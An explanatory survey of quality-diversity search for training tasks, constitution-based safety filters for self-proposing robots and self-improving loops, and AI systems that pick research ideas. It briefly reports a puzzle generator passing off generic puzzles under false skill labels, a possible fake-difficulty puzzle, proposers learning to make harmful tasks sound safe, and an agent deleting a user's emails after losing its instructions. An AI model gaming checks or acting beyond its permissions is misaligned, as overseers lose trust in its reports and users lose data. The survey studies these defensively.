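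People still had to choose the categories. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. A writer would normally care about that interaction, but the grid did not reward it.

### Learning the descriptors from comparisons

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to learn the descriptors themselves from people. A person sees three items and says which of two is more like the third. A model converts each item into a short list of numbers, usually two, and the search uses these numbers as its descriptors.

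The model learns by minimising the triplet loss. If the person says that item 1 is more like item 2 than item 3, the loss is

loss = max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two items' descriptors and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero only when item 3 is farther from item 1 than item 2 is, by at least the margin.

Suppose a person sees a close-up of a bear on rocks, a close-up of a bear in a meadow, and a distant bear on rocks, and says that the two close-ups are more alike than the two pictures with rocks. The model currently puts the close-ups 0.9 apart and the pictures with rocks 0.6 apart. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.8. Training moves the close-ups closer together and the pictures with rocks further apart. At distances of 0.7 and 0.9, the order matches the person's answer, but the loss is still 0.3 because the gap of 0.2 is smaller than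 the margin. At 0.4 and 1.1, the loss is zero. After many such answers, one descriptor may come to represent the bear's size in the picture.

Unlike the preference feedback used to train a reward model, these answers don't indicate which picture is better. A separate score measures quality, so people can define variety without agreeing on what is good.

Early in a search, the solutions are mostly poor, so descriptors learned from them may not suit the better ones found later. Ding and colleagues therefore updated the descriptors four times, at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search. For each update, they used a quarter of the available comparisons and then re-sorted the archive.

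They tested the method in three domains:

| Domain | What the search varied | Comparisons used | Source of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arm | Angles of 10 joints | 1,000 | Calculated from the position of the arm's tip |
| Maze | A small network that steers a robot | 200 | Calculated from the robot's final position |
| Images | Starting noise for the image generator Stable Diffusion | 10,000 | Predicted by DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements |

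No person answered questions during any of these searches. In the arm and maze experiments, a program answered every question by measuring distances between positions. These two experiments therefore tested whether the method could recover known descriptors from comparisons, but not whether people's sense of similarity would produce useful ones.

The known positions also served as hand-made descriptors for comparison. The table gives quality-diversity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for all solutions found during the search and for those left in the final archive. All scores use the hand-made grid.

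| Source of descriptors | Arm, all found | Arm, archive | Maze, all found | Maze, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Comparisons, with updates | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Comparisons, learned once at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| No feedback, best of four versions | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that their method closely matches hand-made descriptors, which is true of the solutions found during the search. The final archives scored worse than those built with hand-made descriptors, especially in the maze, where they scored about half as much and no better than archives built with no feedback. The search found varied solutions, but the learned grid discarded many of them. Archive scores matter more for task selection because an open-ended system builds on what its archive keeps.

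Errors in the answers also hurt the archive more than the search. When the researchers reversed 20% of the answers in the arm experiment, the score for all solutions fell from 72.5 to 62.6 and the archive score from 56.4 to 35.4. Reversing 5% made little difference. Real raters may well disagree as often as 20% of the time. In Bradley and colleagues' study, two people chose different categories for 27% of the texts, although they were answering a different kind of question.

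The image experiment provides better evidence about human judgments, because 50 online workers per prompt compared the final images without knowing their source. They compared the new method's images with those from a baseline that generated the same number of images at random and kept the ones that best matched the prompt. For prompts about a single subject, workers judged the new method's images more varied in 67% of answers and the baseline's in 25%. They also preferred the new method's images, by 58% to 32%.

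People didn't always prefer the more varied images. For pictures of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most found the new method's images more varied, but more than half preferred the other set. The method also produced little visible variety for city centres, probably because DreamSim was poor at distinguishing between them.

### Asking for the most similar and most different pairs

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, developed a similar method at about the same time. A person looks at three behaviours and picks the most similar pair and the most different pair. The researchers then train the descriptors with the Bradley-Terry formula, using each pair's similarity in place of a score.

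They tested it on four simulated walking robots, where the hand-made descriptors were the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. A robot with a varied set of gaits can switch to another if it is damaged. Again, a program answered all 25,000 questions. A person would need about 208 hours to answer them at 30 seconds each.

With these answers, the method identified both pairs correctly 31% to 72% of the time, depending on the robot, compared with one time in six for guessing. The method was more accurate than Ding and colleagues' loss on all four robots, though only barely on the humanoid, and its archive score was higher on three of them. But hand-made descriptors scored about two and a half times as high on average. When people can write suitable descriptors, neither experiment gives a strong reason to learn them from comparisons.

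### When the items are tasks

These experiments all involved choosing texts, images or robot behaviours rather than training tasks. People can judge a poem by reading it, but the value of a training task changes as the learner improves.

A task archive therefore needs regular rescoring. Suppose the short text task in the grid above scores 0.8 because the learner usually fails it. Once the learner has mastered it, its score should be close to zero. If the archive keeps the old score, a new task that scores 0.5 can't replace it, even though the learner would gain more from the new task.

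The closest test that uses tasks is ACES, which Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*. Its tasks are programming puzzles, each a short Python program that checks an answer. In one, the answer must split the digits of 8 to the power of 88 into eight-character strings. A model solves a puzzle by writing a second program whose output passes the check.

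ACES sorts puzzles by the combination of skills they require, from a list of 20 that includes recursion and geometry. There are 21,700 cells, which is the number of ways to choose up to five of the 20 skills. The open model Llama 3 70B does all the work through different prompts:

1. ACES draws a target cell at random. Most cells are empty, so the target usually is too.
2. It takes one puzzle from each of the three nearest occupied cells, favouring harder ones.
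3. The model reads these examples and writes five new puzzles that should need the target skills.
4. The model tries to solve each new puzzle 50 times.
5. It describes each solvable puzzle and labels the skills it requires. The labels determine the cell.

The score measures difficulty, so a puzzle solved in 5 of 50 attempts gets 90 out of 100. ACES discards any puzzle that the model never solves, whatever cell it would fill. This also removes some valid puzzles. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it fails all 50 about 60% of the time. Each cell can hold several puzzles, so a new one doesn't have to replace an old one.

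Each of three ACES runs generated 6,400 puzzles. The runs filled up to 700 cells, far more than a version that varied stored puzzles without a target. Eleven language models solved an average of 60% of the problems in an existing benchmark but only 19% of those generated by one version of ACES.

The number of filled cells depends on the labels, which were often wrong. Pourcel and colleagues labelled 60 puzzles by hand and found that 71% of the model's labels matched theirs. The model typically gives a puzzle two or three labels, and all of them must be right for the puzzle to be placed in the correct cell. If errors are independent, that happens at most half the time with two labels and about a third of the time with three. The puzzles were also more varied according to two embedding models, including one that none of the compared methods had used, so labelling errors don't fully explain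 the advantage.

### Filling cells with false labels

In a test that started with only three puzzles, an early version of ACES filled most of its cells, but the variety existed only in the labels. The model wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in the descriptions, even though the puzzles didn't need those skills. The labelling step then repeated the list. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the test in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour.

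The false labels spread through the archive. A simple puzzle with a rare combination of labels was almost alone in its part of the grid, so ACES used it as an example more often and copied its misleading description into new puzzles. Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by generating the description in a separate step that did not mention the requested skills.

ACES did not train the model that wrote these puzzles, but the archive had a similar effect because it stored the judge's mistakes, which ACES then showed to the model as examples.

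Measured difficulty is harder to fake than a label, but it can still be faked. Pourcel and colleagues point out that a puzzle could randomly accept any answer with a probability of 1 in 50. Such a puzzle would pass the solvability test about 64% of the time and usually score 94 or more, despite having nothing to solve. They didn't see this happen. They also acknowledge that puzzles should make sense and be hard for good reasons, which difficulty alone can't establish.

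ACES doesn't show whether the puzzles are worth learning from, because the researchers didn't train a learner on them. They suggest doing so in future, with learning progress as the score.

### Why empty cells let harmful tasks in

Quality-diversity search has a safety problem that follows from its rule for storing solutions. Wang and colleagues explain that researchers keep scores at zero or above so that filling a cell never lowers the total score. Adding any task with a score above zero to an empty cell therefore raises the total, even if nobody would want a learner to practise that task.

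The earlier grid of programming tasks now has a total of 3.4, and its long network cell holds a harmless task that scores 0.2. The search then proposes a program that copies itself onto other people's computers without permission. This task is difficult but solvable, so it scores 0.9 for difficulty. The table shows what happens under four rules.

| Rule | Harmful task's score | If the cell is empty | If the cell holds the harmless task |
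|---|---|---|---|
| Score difficulty only | 0.9 | Stored | Replaces the harmless task |
| Subtract 0.5 for harm | 0.4 | Stored | Replaces the harmless task |
| Multiply by zero for harm | 0 | Stored, unless the rule requires a score above zero | Discarded |
| Reject harmful tasks before scoring | None | Cell stays empty | Discarded |

The penalty of 0.5 fails because the harmful task competes only within its own cell, where its score of 0.4 only has to beat 0.2. A search that kept the three best tasks overall would discard it, since the others score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Once stored in the grid, the harmful task stays until the search finds a higher-scoring task of the same kind, and until then the search can build new tasks from it.

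Multiplying a task's score by zero doesn't always keep it out of the search, because MAP-Elites stores any solution that falls in an empty cell. The task can then become the starting point for others. A hard constraint avoids this by rejecting the task before the search compares scores. ACES already rejects unsolvable puzzles this way, and a system could also reject harmful tasks, for instance by using a written list of principles to identify them.

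Even a hard constraint will be tested repeatedly if every task in a cell is harmful, because the cell stays empty and a search that draws its targets at random, as ACES does, keeps returning to it. In a grid of six cells, about 100 of every 600 proposals would aim at that cell. If the filter misses 1% of harmful tasks, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 attempts is about 63%. Deleting the cell would prevent this, but only if the descriptors separate harmful tasks from harmless ones. Descriptors based on skills may not, since testing the security of your own network may require a tool that needs exactly the same skills as one for breaking into someone else's.

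None of these experiments measured how often harmful items enter an archive by accident. In Rainbow Teaming, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues deliberately filled an archive with harmful items, using a version of MAP-Elites to collect many kinds of prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Developers can use these prompts to make models more robust. The method works for this purpose because only the score and the constraints, not the archive rule, distinguish harmful items from harmless ones.

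Pourcel and colleagues warn that open-ended searches could discover harmful bots or programs for cyberattacks. They argue that a search like ACES needs a great deal of feedback, which should either limit its use by bad actors or make them easier to detect. This is less reassuring given that each of their experiments took about 20 hours on a single machine with four graphics processors. The argument also applies only to deliberate misuse, and a well-intentioned search can also fill a cell with something harmful.

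## Written principles as a filter on tasks

A hard constraint keeps a harmful task out of an archive only if something can recognise that the task is harmful. An AI judge could try to recognise harmful tasks by applying a constitution, a written list of principles. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, a method for training chat assistants that was designed to judge answers to people's requests, not to choose tasks for a learner.

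### How Constitutional AI judges answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles and had language models apply them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It does this four times, with a new random choice each time. In the wifi example, the rewritten answer advises against the break-in because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

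In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model uses a randomly drawn principle to pick the less harmful one. These choices train a preference model, which scores answers as the reward model of Christiano and colleagues does. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model to write answers that score highly. The preference model learned harmlessness from 182,831 AI comparisons and helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons.

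Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, while the earlier labellers had rewarded evasion.

To filter tasks, the method needs a yes-or-no verdict on each one, because comparisons alone can't set a cut-off. It also needs to apply every principle. Drawing one of the 16 at random works for training a preference model, which learns from many thousands of comparisons, but a single random check would usually miss a task that breaks only one principle. However, checking all 16 separately rejects more harmless tasks. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of harmless tasks and the errors are independent, the 16 checks together reject 28% of them (1 − 0.98^16).

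### Three places to apply a principle

Zhang and colleagues suggested in an appendix on safety that AI feedback could update OMNI's judge of interestingness and make dangerous tasks less likely to be selected. They didn't test the idea and said more research is needed to find out how well it would work.

Making a dangerous task less likely may not be enough. In the earlier example, OMNI's reduced weight still left a boring task with about 0.07% of training. At that share, a learner would try a dangerous task more than 600 times in a million attempts. Collecting wood that often is harmless, but a dangerous task could start a fire on the first attempt.

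Suppose a household robot chooses its own practice tasks, and its proposer writes "heat oil until it smokes". The task is new, the robot can probably learn it, and a smoke sensor can check the result. A principle such as "do not create a risk of fire" could act at three points:

| Where the principle acts | Effect on "heat oil until it smokes" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the proposer's prompt | The proposer is less likely to write it | The proposer may not follow the instruction |
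| Veto before training | The robot never attempts it if the judge recognises the danger | A dangerous task that the judge misses goes ahead as normal |
| Term in the proposer's reward | The proposer learns to write fewer tasks like it | The robot may attempt it first, and a high enough reward for novelty can outweigh the penalty |

Instructions are easy to add and save the system from writing tasks it would then reject, but they work only while they remain in the prompt. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), which argues for more safety research before open-ended agents are deployed, describes an agent built with OpenClaw that began deleting a user's emails. The agent had instructions to ask before acting, but it lost them when the software condensed the agent's overfull working memory. A separate judge that receives the principles again with every task avoids this failure, provided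 the system can't edit them.

A penalty in the reward changes what the proposer writes in future, but it doesn't stop the current task. Rewards for difficulty require the learner to attempt the task several times, so the robot could make the oil smoke eight times before the penalty had any effect.

A proposer trained on the judge's score might also learn to make tasks sound safe. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against their preference model made assistants overly harsh or led them to add stock reassurances to most answers to harmful prompts. A proposer could similarly learn to write tasks such as "carefully heat oil until it smokes, following all safety rules". The same problem can affect a veto if the system trains the proposer on which tasks pass.

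### How novelty outbids a penalty

Suppose the system scores tasks with a weighted penalty:

score = novelty − 2 × harm

Harm runs from 0 to 1, and novelty is a task's distance from its nearest neighbour in the archive. The invented figures below show two choices, one early in training and one after the archive has filled with safe cooking tasks.

| Stage | Task | Novelty | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
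| Early | Boil an egg | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Early | Heat oil until it smokes | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Late | Boil an egg in a smaller pan | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Late | Heat oil until it smokes | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The penalty works at first, and the system picks the egg. Later, the remaining safe tasks have become so familiar that the system picks the smoking oil, even though neither the oil's harm rating nor the weight on harm has changed. A short test at the start of training would not have revealed this.

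Raising the weight from 2 to 3 would bring the oil's late score down to −0.5. But it would also penalise useful tasks with a small risk, such as chopping a carrot, and the novelty of a still more novel dangerous task could outweigh the larger penalty. A penalty works much like a veto only if it is larger than the highest novelty score a task can get.

A veto removes a task no matter how novel it is. Sheth and colleagues list both rejection and penalties as ways to constrain exploration. They also argue that open-ended systems can't maximise safety, speed and novelty at once. A penalty lets the system make that trade-off separately for each task, whereas a veto fixes part of it in advance.

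### Rules for robots that propose their own tasks

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) ran the closest direct test of these options in *AutoRT*, using robots in real offices and kitchens. One model described what each robot's camera saw, and a language model proposed tasks for that scene. A filter, also a prompted language model, then either rejected each task with a reason or assigned it to a person controlling the robot remotely, a script for picking up an object, or a learned controller.

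Both the proposer and the filter received a "robot constitution". It starts with an adapted version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, including a rule against injuring people. Other rules forbid tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical objects. The rest describe the robot's limits, such as having only one arm and being unable to lift anything heavier than a book.

None of these rules mentions heat or fire. A model might reject the smoking-oil task because an electric hob is an electrical object. If the hob were gas, the model would have to infer the danger from the general rules against injuring people and endangering the robot.

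Ahn and colleagues tested the rules in five scenes with people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals, removing the rules from the proposer, the filter or both. They also tried a proposer prompted to suggest unsafe tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that were both safe and feasible, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Filter | Proposer prompted to be unsafe | Proposer without rules | Proposer with rules |
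|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% (49) | 18% (50) | 70% (50) |
| Filter without rules | 26% (43) | 15% (34) | 67% (39) |
| Filter with rules | 87% (15) | 57% (14) | 83% (30) |

A filter without written rules had almost no effect, so the benefit came from the rules and not merely from asking a model to check the tasks. Giving the rules only to the proposer worked better than giving them only to the filter. It left 35 acceptable tasks (70% of those remaining), compared with 8 (57%). Giving the rules to both raised the acceptable share to 83%, but the filter then discarded 10 of the 35 acceptable tasks along with 10 of the 15 unsuitable ones.

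These scenes were deliberately difficult. In a sample of 64 ordinary scenes, the proposer with rules wrote 259 tasks, of which 31 were unsuitable. The filter caught 17 of the 31, or 55%, and also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all meant for human operators, who refused to do them. The proposer was prompted to write complex and creative tasks for operators, and Ahn and colleagues attribute the errors to this emphasis on variety.

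The figures measure suitability rather than safety alone, so a harmless task that needs two arms counts as unsuitable. The robots collected data, and the researchers separately trained one model on it to check that the data was useful, so this wasn't a self-improving loop. Ahn and colleagues conclude that some unsafe tasks will always get past the filter and that people still need to supervise. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on a joint was too high.

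### The arithmetic of a veto

Even a much better filter lets some dangerous tasks through. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 tasks, of which 1% are dangerous, and a judge catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless ones. The second column of figures shows the results if exploration raises the dangerous share to 10%.

| | 1% dangerous | 10% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals | 100 | 1,000 |
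| Dangerous tasks let through | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless tasks discarded | 198 | 180 |
| Tasks accepted in total | 9,707 | 8,870 |
| Dangerous share of accepted tasks | 0.05% | 0.56% |

The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but ten times as many dangerous tasks get through. Exploration could cause such a rise if the system runs out of new harmless tasks, keeps returning to an empty cell that only harmful tasks can fill, or uses dangerous tasks that got through earlier as examples for new proposals. A developer who measured the judge's accuracy once, on early proposals, would therefore underestimate the number of dangerous tasks accepted later.

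A catch rate of 95% is also optimistic. AutoRT's filter came close, catching 34 of 36, only when the proposer was prompted to suggest plainly unsafe tasks. If its error rates on ordinary scenes applied here, the filter would miss about 45 of the 100 dangerous tasks and reject roughly 1,200 harmless ones.

People can correct wrongful rejections much faster than wrongful acceptances. In the 1% case, the judge rejects 293 tasks, and a person who spends 30 seconds on each could review them all in about two and a half hours and restore the 198 harmless ones. Finding the 5 dangerous tasks among the 9,707 accepted would take about 81 hours. A developer with time for some human review could therefore make the judge stricter and have people check its rejections.

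If two judges with the same accuracy made unrelated mistakes, adding the second would cut the expected number of dangerous tasks from 5 to 0.25, but raise the number of harmless tasks lost from 198 to 392. AutoRT's results suggest that when successive checks use the same rules, their mistakes are partly related. The filter with rules caught 35 of 41 unsuitable tasks when the proposer had not been given the rules, but only 10 of 15 when it had. The numbers are small, but tasks that get past the rules once are probably harder to catch by applying them again.

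### Why a task is harder to judge than an answer

A judge reads an answer after it is complete, but a task description refers to something that hasn't happened yet, and its wording may not reveal the harm the task could cause.

A task may be harmful because of the skill it teaches. A robot that practises heating oil in a simulator burns nothing, but it may then be able to start a fire in a real kitchen. The judge would have to predict what the learner will be able to do after training and how someone might use that ability. Rejecting every skill that could be misused would be too strict, since a robot needs to control a hob to cook.

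Harm can also come from a combination of skills. "Turn on the hob" and "leave the kitchen and close the door" are both reasonable tasks, but a robot that does the first and then the second leaves the hob on and unattended. A judge that reads one task at a time has no reason to reject either. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because 50 skills form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

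The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that safety needs checking both when a system selects an update and when it reuses the result. For the robot, this would mean checking "turn on the hob" before training and again whenever a new task builds on it. The later checks can account for skills the robot has gained since the task was first approved.

Finally, whether a task is harmful may depend on the setting. A cook might heat oil until it smokes to season a pan, with the extractor fan on and someone watching, but doing the same beneath a curtain or within a child's reach is dangerous. AutoRT's filter couldn't make this distinction from its published prompt, which contains the rules and the proposed tasks but no description of the scene.

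*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a check in which a model receives an instruction along with its context and an image. The model decides whether the instruction directly violates the constitution, cites the rule and suggests a fix, such as moving a knife away from someone's fingers. In one version of the prompt, the model first lists other instructions that would and would not break the rules in that setting. This makes the check more specific, but the model can still judge only what the image and context show.

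When only one detail of a task is dangerous, revising the task can be more useful than rejecting it. For the oil task, a judge could propose "heat the oil to frying temperature, then turn off the hob", much as a model revises its harmful answers in Constitutional AI. The robot would still learn to control heat.

### Tests in self-improving systems

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules in the training loops of Absolute Zero and R-Zero, another method that trains a proposer and a learner together. One version followed the original training procedure. Another added fixed rules to the prompts, including bans on harmful code and on manipulating rewards. In the full version, a separate language model also reviewed the tasks, reasoning, answers and results, and a summary of its criticisms went into the prompts for later steps.

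The table shows the average rate at which harmful prompts succeeded against the trained models, in per cent. Lower is better.

| Training method and model size | No added rules | Fixed rules | Rules and AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 3B coding model | 24.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Absolute Zero, 7B general model | 19.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| Absolute Zero, 7B coding model | 21.1 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
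| Absolute Zero, 14B coding model | 15.6 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| R-Zero, 4B | 16.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 12.8 | 11.2 | 7.9 |

Fixed rules lowered the rate by 0.1 to 1.9 points, and the reviewer lowered it by a further 0.5 to 4.1. Both reductions occurred in all six models, which is more convincing than any single difference. Shi and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each trained model, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

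The reviewer's effect was larger on a test of 41 cases in which misleading memories could lead the model to take shortcuts, such as giving a customer an unjustified refund. The R-Zero 8B model avoided the shortcuts in 34% of cases without added rules, 44% with fixed rules and 73% with the reviewer. But people had already written a warning against unnecessary freebies and other overcompensation into the reviewer's instructions, so the test partly measures whether the reviewer can pass that warning on, as with the judge's prompt in Self-Guided Self-Play.

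The experiment provides little evidence about filtering tasks. The fixed rules went to both the proposer and the learner, so the results don't show whether safer tasks or safer answers made the difference. The reviewer's checklist for the task itself covers only malicious intent and attempts to hijack the prompt. Removing the review of tasks worsened the five coding, mathematics and safety measures by an average of 5.2%, compared with 14.3% for removing feedback on the results of running the code.

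AutoRT therefore tests a veto without a self-improving loop, while ANCHOR tests such a loop but does not isolate the effect of a veto. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled test of a veto inside a self-improving loop, though one may exist. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) raises the broader open question of whether a loop can stay safe over repeated cycles when people have no input into its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

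Researchers could measure the effect of a principle-based veto directly by training three copies of the same learner: one with the veto, one without it, and one with the same number of tasks removed at random. They would then test all three on harmful requests. Comparing the first and third learners would show whether any change in safety came from which tasks the judge removed or from training on fewer tasks.

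## Choosing research questions by AI and human ratings

After a filter has removed the harmful tasks, a system still has to choose among the rest. When the tasks are research questions, people can test that choice by rating an idea, carrying out the research and comparing the rating with the result. One study did this with 43 ideas. Those written by a language model got higher ratings than the others before researchers tried them, but not afterward.

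### How The AI Scientist picks its ideas

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that invents machine-learning research ideas, runs the experiments and writes each one up as a paper for less than $15. People set the general direction by supplying a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. The system then builds an archive of ideas:

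1. A language model reads the archive, which can include review scores for ideas the system has already carried out, and proposes an interesting new direction.
2. It writes a description and an experiment plan, and scores its own idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
3. It criticises and revises the idea over several rounds.
4. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards the idea if it is too similar to published work.

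The model's own scores play a similar role to the interestingness judges in simulated worlds, but only the literature search removes ideas. It can identify repeats of published ideas, but not ideas that nobody has published because they aren't worth pursuing.

After the experiments, a reviewer based on GPT-4o scores the finished paper, and those scores can influence the next ideas. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. Its average accuracy across accepted and rejected papers was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers at another conference. But it accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, versus a rate of 17% for the human reviewers.

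That error matters more when most papers are weak. Suppose 100 of 1,000 automated papers deserve acceptance. At the measured error rates, the reviewer would accept 61 of these and 279 of the other 900, so about four in five accepted papers wouldn't deserve it.

A second version, The AI Scientist-v2, works without the starting program. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a 2025 conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as they had agreed in advance. But Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoDiscovery* that people had filtered the system's ideas, so the result isn't evidence that the system can choose good questions on its own.

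### Turning a change of belief into a score

Agarwal and colleagues argue that interestingness is a poor guide to research because even scientists disagree about it. Their system, AutoDiscovery, receives a dataset but no question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data, and earns a reward if the result reverses a language model's belief about the hypothesis. They base the reward on Bayesian surprise, which measures how far evidence moves an observer's beliefs.

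To estimate the belief, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, then shows it the result and asks 30 more times. The estimates are

belief before = (1 + "true" answers before) / 32

belief after = (1 + "true" answers before + "true" answers after) / 62

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator starts the belief at complete uncertainty, as if the model had already answered "true" once and "false" once. A surprise occurs when the belief moves from one side of 0.5 to the other.

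Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before it sees the result, which gives a belief of 25/32, or 0.78. If it answers "true" only 3 times afterwards, the belief falls to 28/62, or 0.45, and the finding counts as a surprise. If it answers "true" 12 times afterwards, the belief falls to 37/62, or 0.60, and the finding doesn't count as a surprise, even though most of the answers after the result were "false".

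The calculation includes the earlier answers because the model gives them too little weight on its own. In one test, GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was initially 0.96. After the model read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief dropped to 0.51, as though it had started with no opinion. The explicit calculation gave 0.74.

At first, the reward was 1 for a surprise and 0 for anything else. In February 2026, the researchers replaced this with a graded reward based on the change in average belief, so that results that fall just short of a surprise also earn some reward. The change is 0.33 in the first example and 0.18 in the second.

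AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on earlier hypotheses and their results. To decide which branch to extend, it calculates

branch score = surprises / visits + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the system has rarely tried. C sets the balance between them. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 24 visits. A branch with 6 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86, and a branch with 1 surprise in 4 visits scores 0.25 + 1.26 = 1.51. The system tries the second branch next, although a slightly smaller share of its visits produced surprises.

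This search found 5% to 29% more surprises than the alternatives on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each dataset. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, the search did no better than one that always extended the most surprising branch.

### Surprising to people, but no more useful

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four rewards by having people rate 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses. One reward was Bayesian surprise. For the other three, the system asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people rated each hypothesis, and the table shows their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

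| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The paper concludes that two-thirds of the discoveries also surprised "domain experts". These were online survey workers with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject, and some knew little about the dataset they were judging. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. The overall figure of 0.67 is higher than the figure for any of the three familiarity groups (0.64 for low, 0.66 for medium and 0.62 for high), so the researchers must have calculated it differently, perhaps by first combining the three ratings of each hypothesis.

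The survey asked people what they believed about each hypothesis, not whether they were surprised. The researchers presumably counted a surprise when that belief conflicted with the result. Of the four rewards, only Bayesian surprise is based on such a conflict, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

The four rewards scored almost the same on interest and usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that both terms are too vague to guide a search. The similar scores also mean that rewarding surprise didn't lead the system to questions people considered more worth asking.

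Searching for surprising results may also select for mistakes. Suppose 10 of 500 experiments (2%) are flawed and all 10 give surprising results, as do a fifth of the 490 sound experiments. About 9% of the 108 surprising results would then come from flawed experiments. When the researchers checked 175 experiments on one dataset, they judged about 98% valid, but they didn't report a separate figure for the surprising ones.

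Small datasets create a similar problem. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were relationships that the model expected but the data did not support. A real relationship can easily go undetected in a small sample, and one of the published analyses used data from only 80 people.

### Expert ratings of untried ideas

In a larger test of human ratings, Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 language-technology researchers to write one idea each (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024). All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, coding and mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A language model then rewrote all the full proposals, human and AI, in the same style to hide who had written them.

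Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing their source. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This gap is a little under half a standard deviation and remained significant whether the analysis treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the independent units. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for AI ideas and 4.68 for human ones. The human ideas may not have been their writers' best, since most writers thought of their idea during the study and, on average, ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

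The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The reviewers also disagreed widely with each other. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then tested whether the other half would sort them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

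AI judges agreed with the reviewers even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 53.3%, and The AI Scientist's reviewer reached 43.3%. In an earlier test, the researchers had converted pairs of conference submissions into proposals, and Claude picked the one whose paper had been accepted 71.4% of the time. The two tests aren't identical, but the drop suggests that a judge's success with completed research may not carry over to untried ideas.

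AI ratings may also depend on different qualities than human ratings do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI-written reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than experts' reviews did.

### The same ideas after the research

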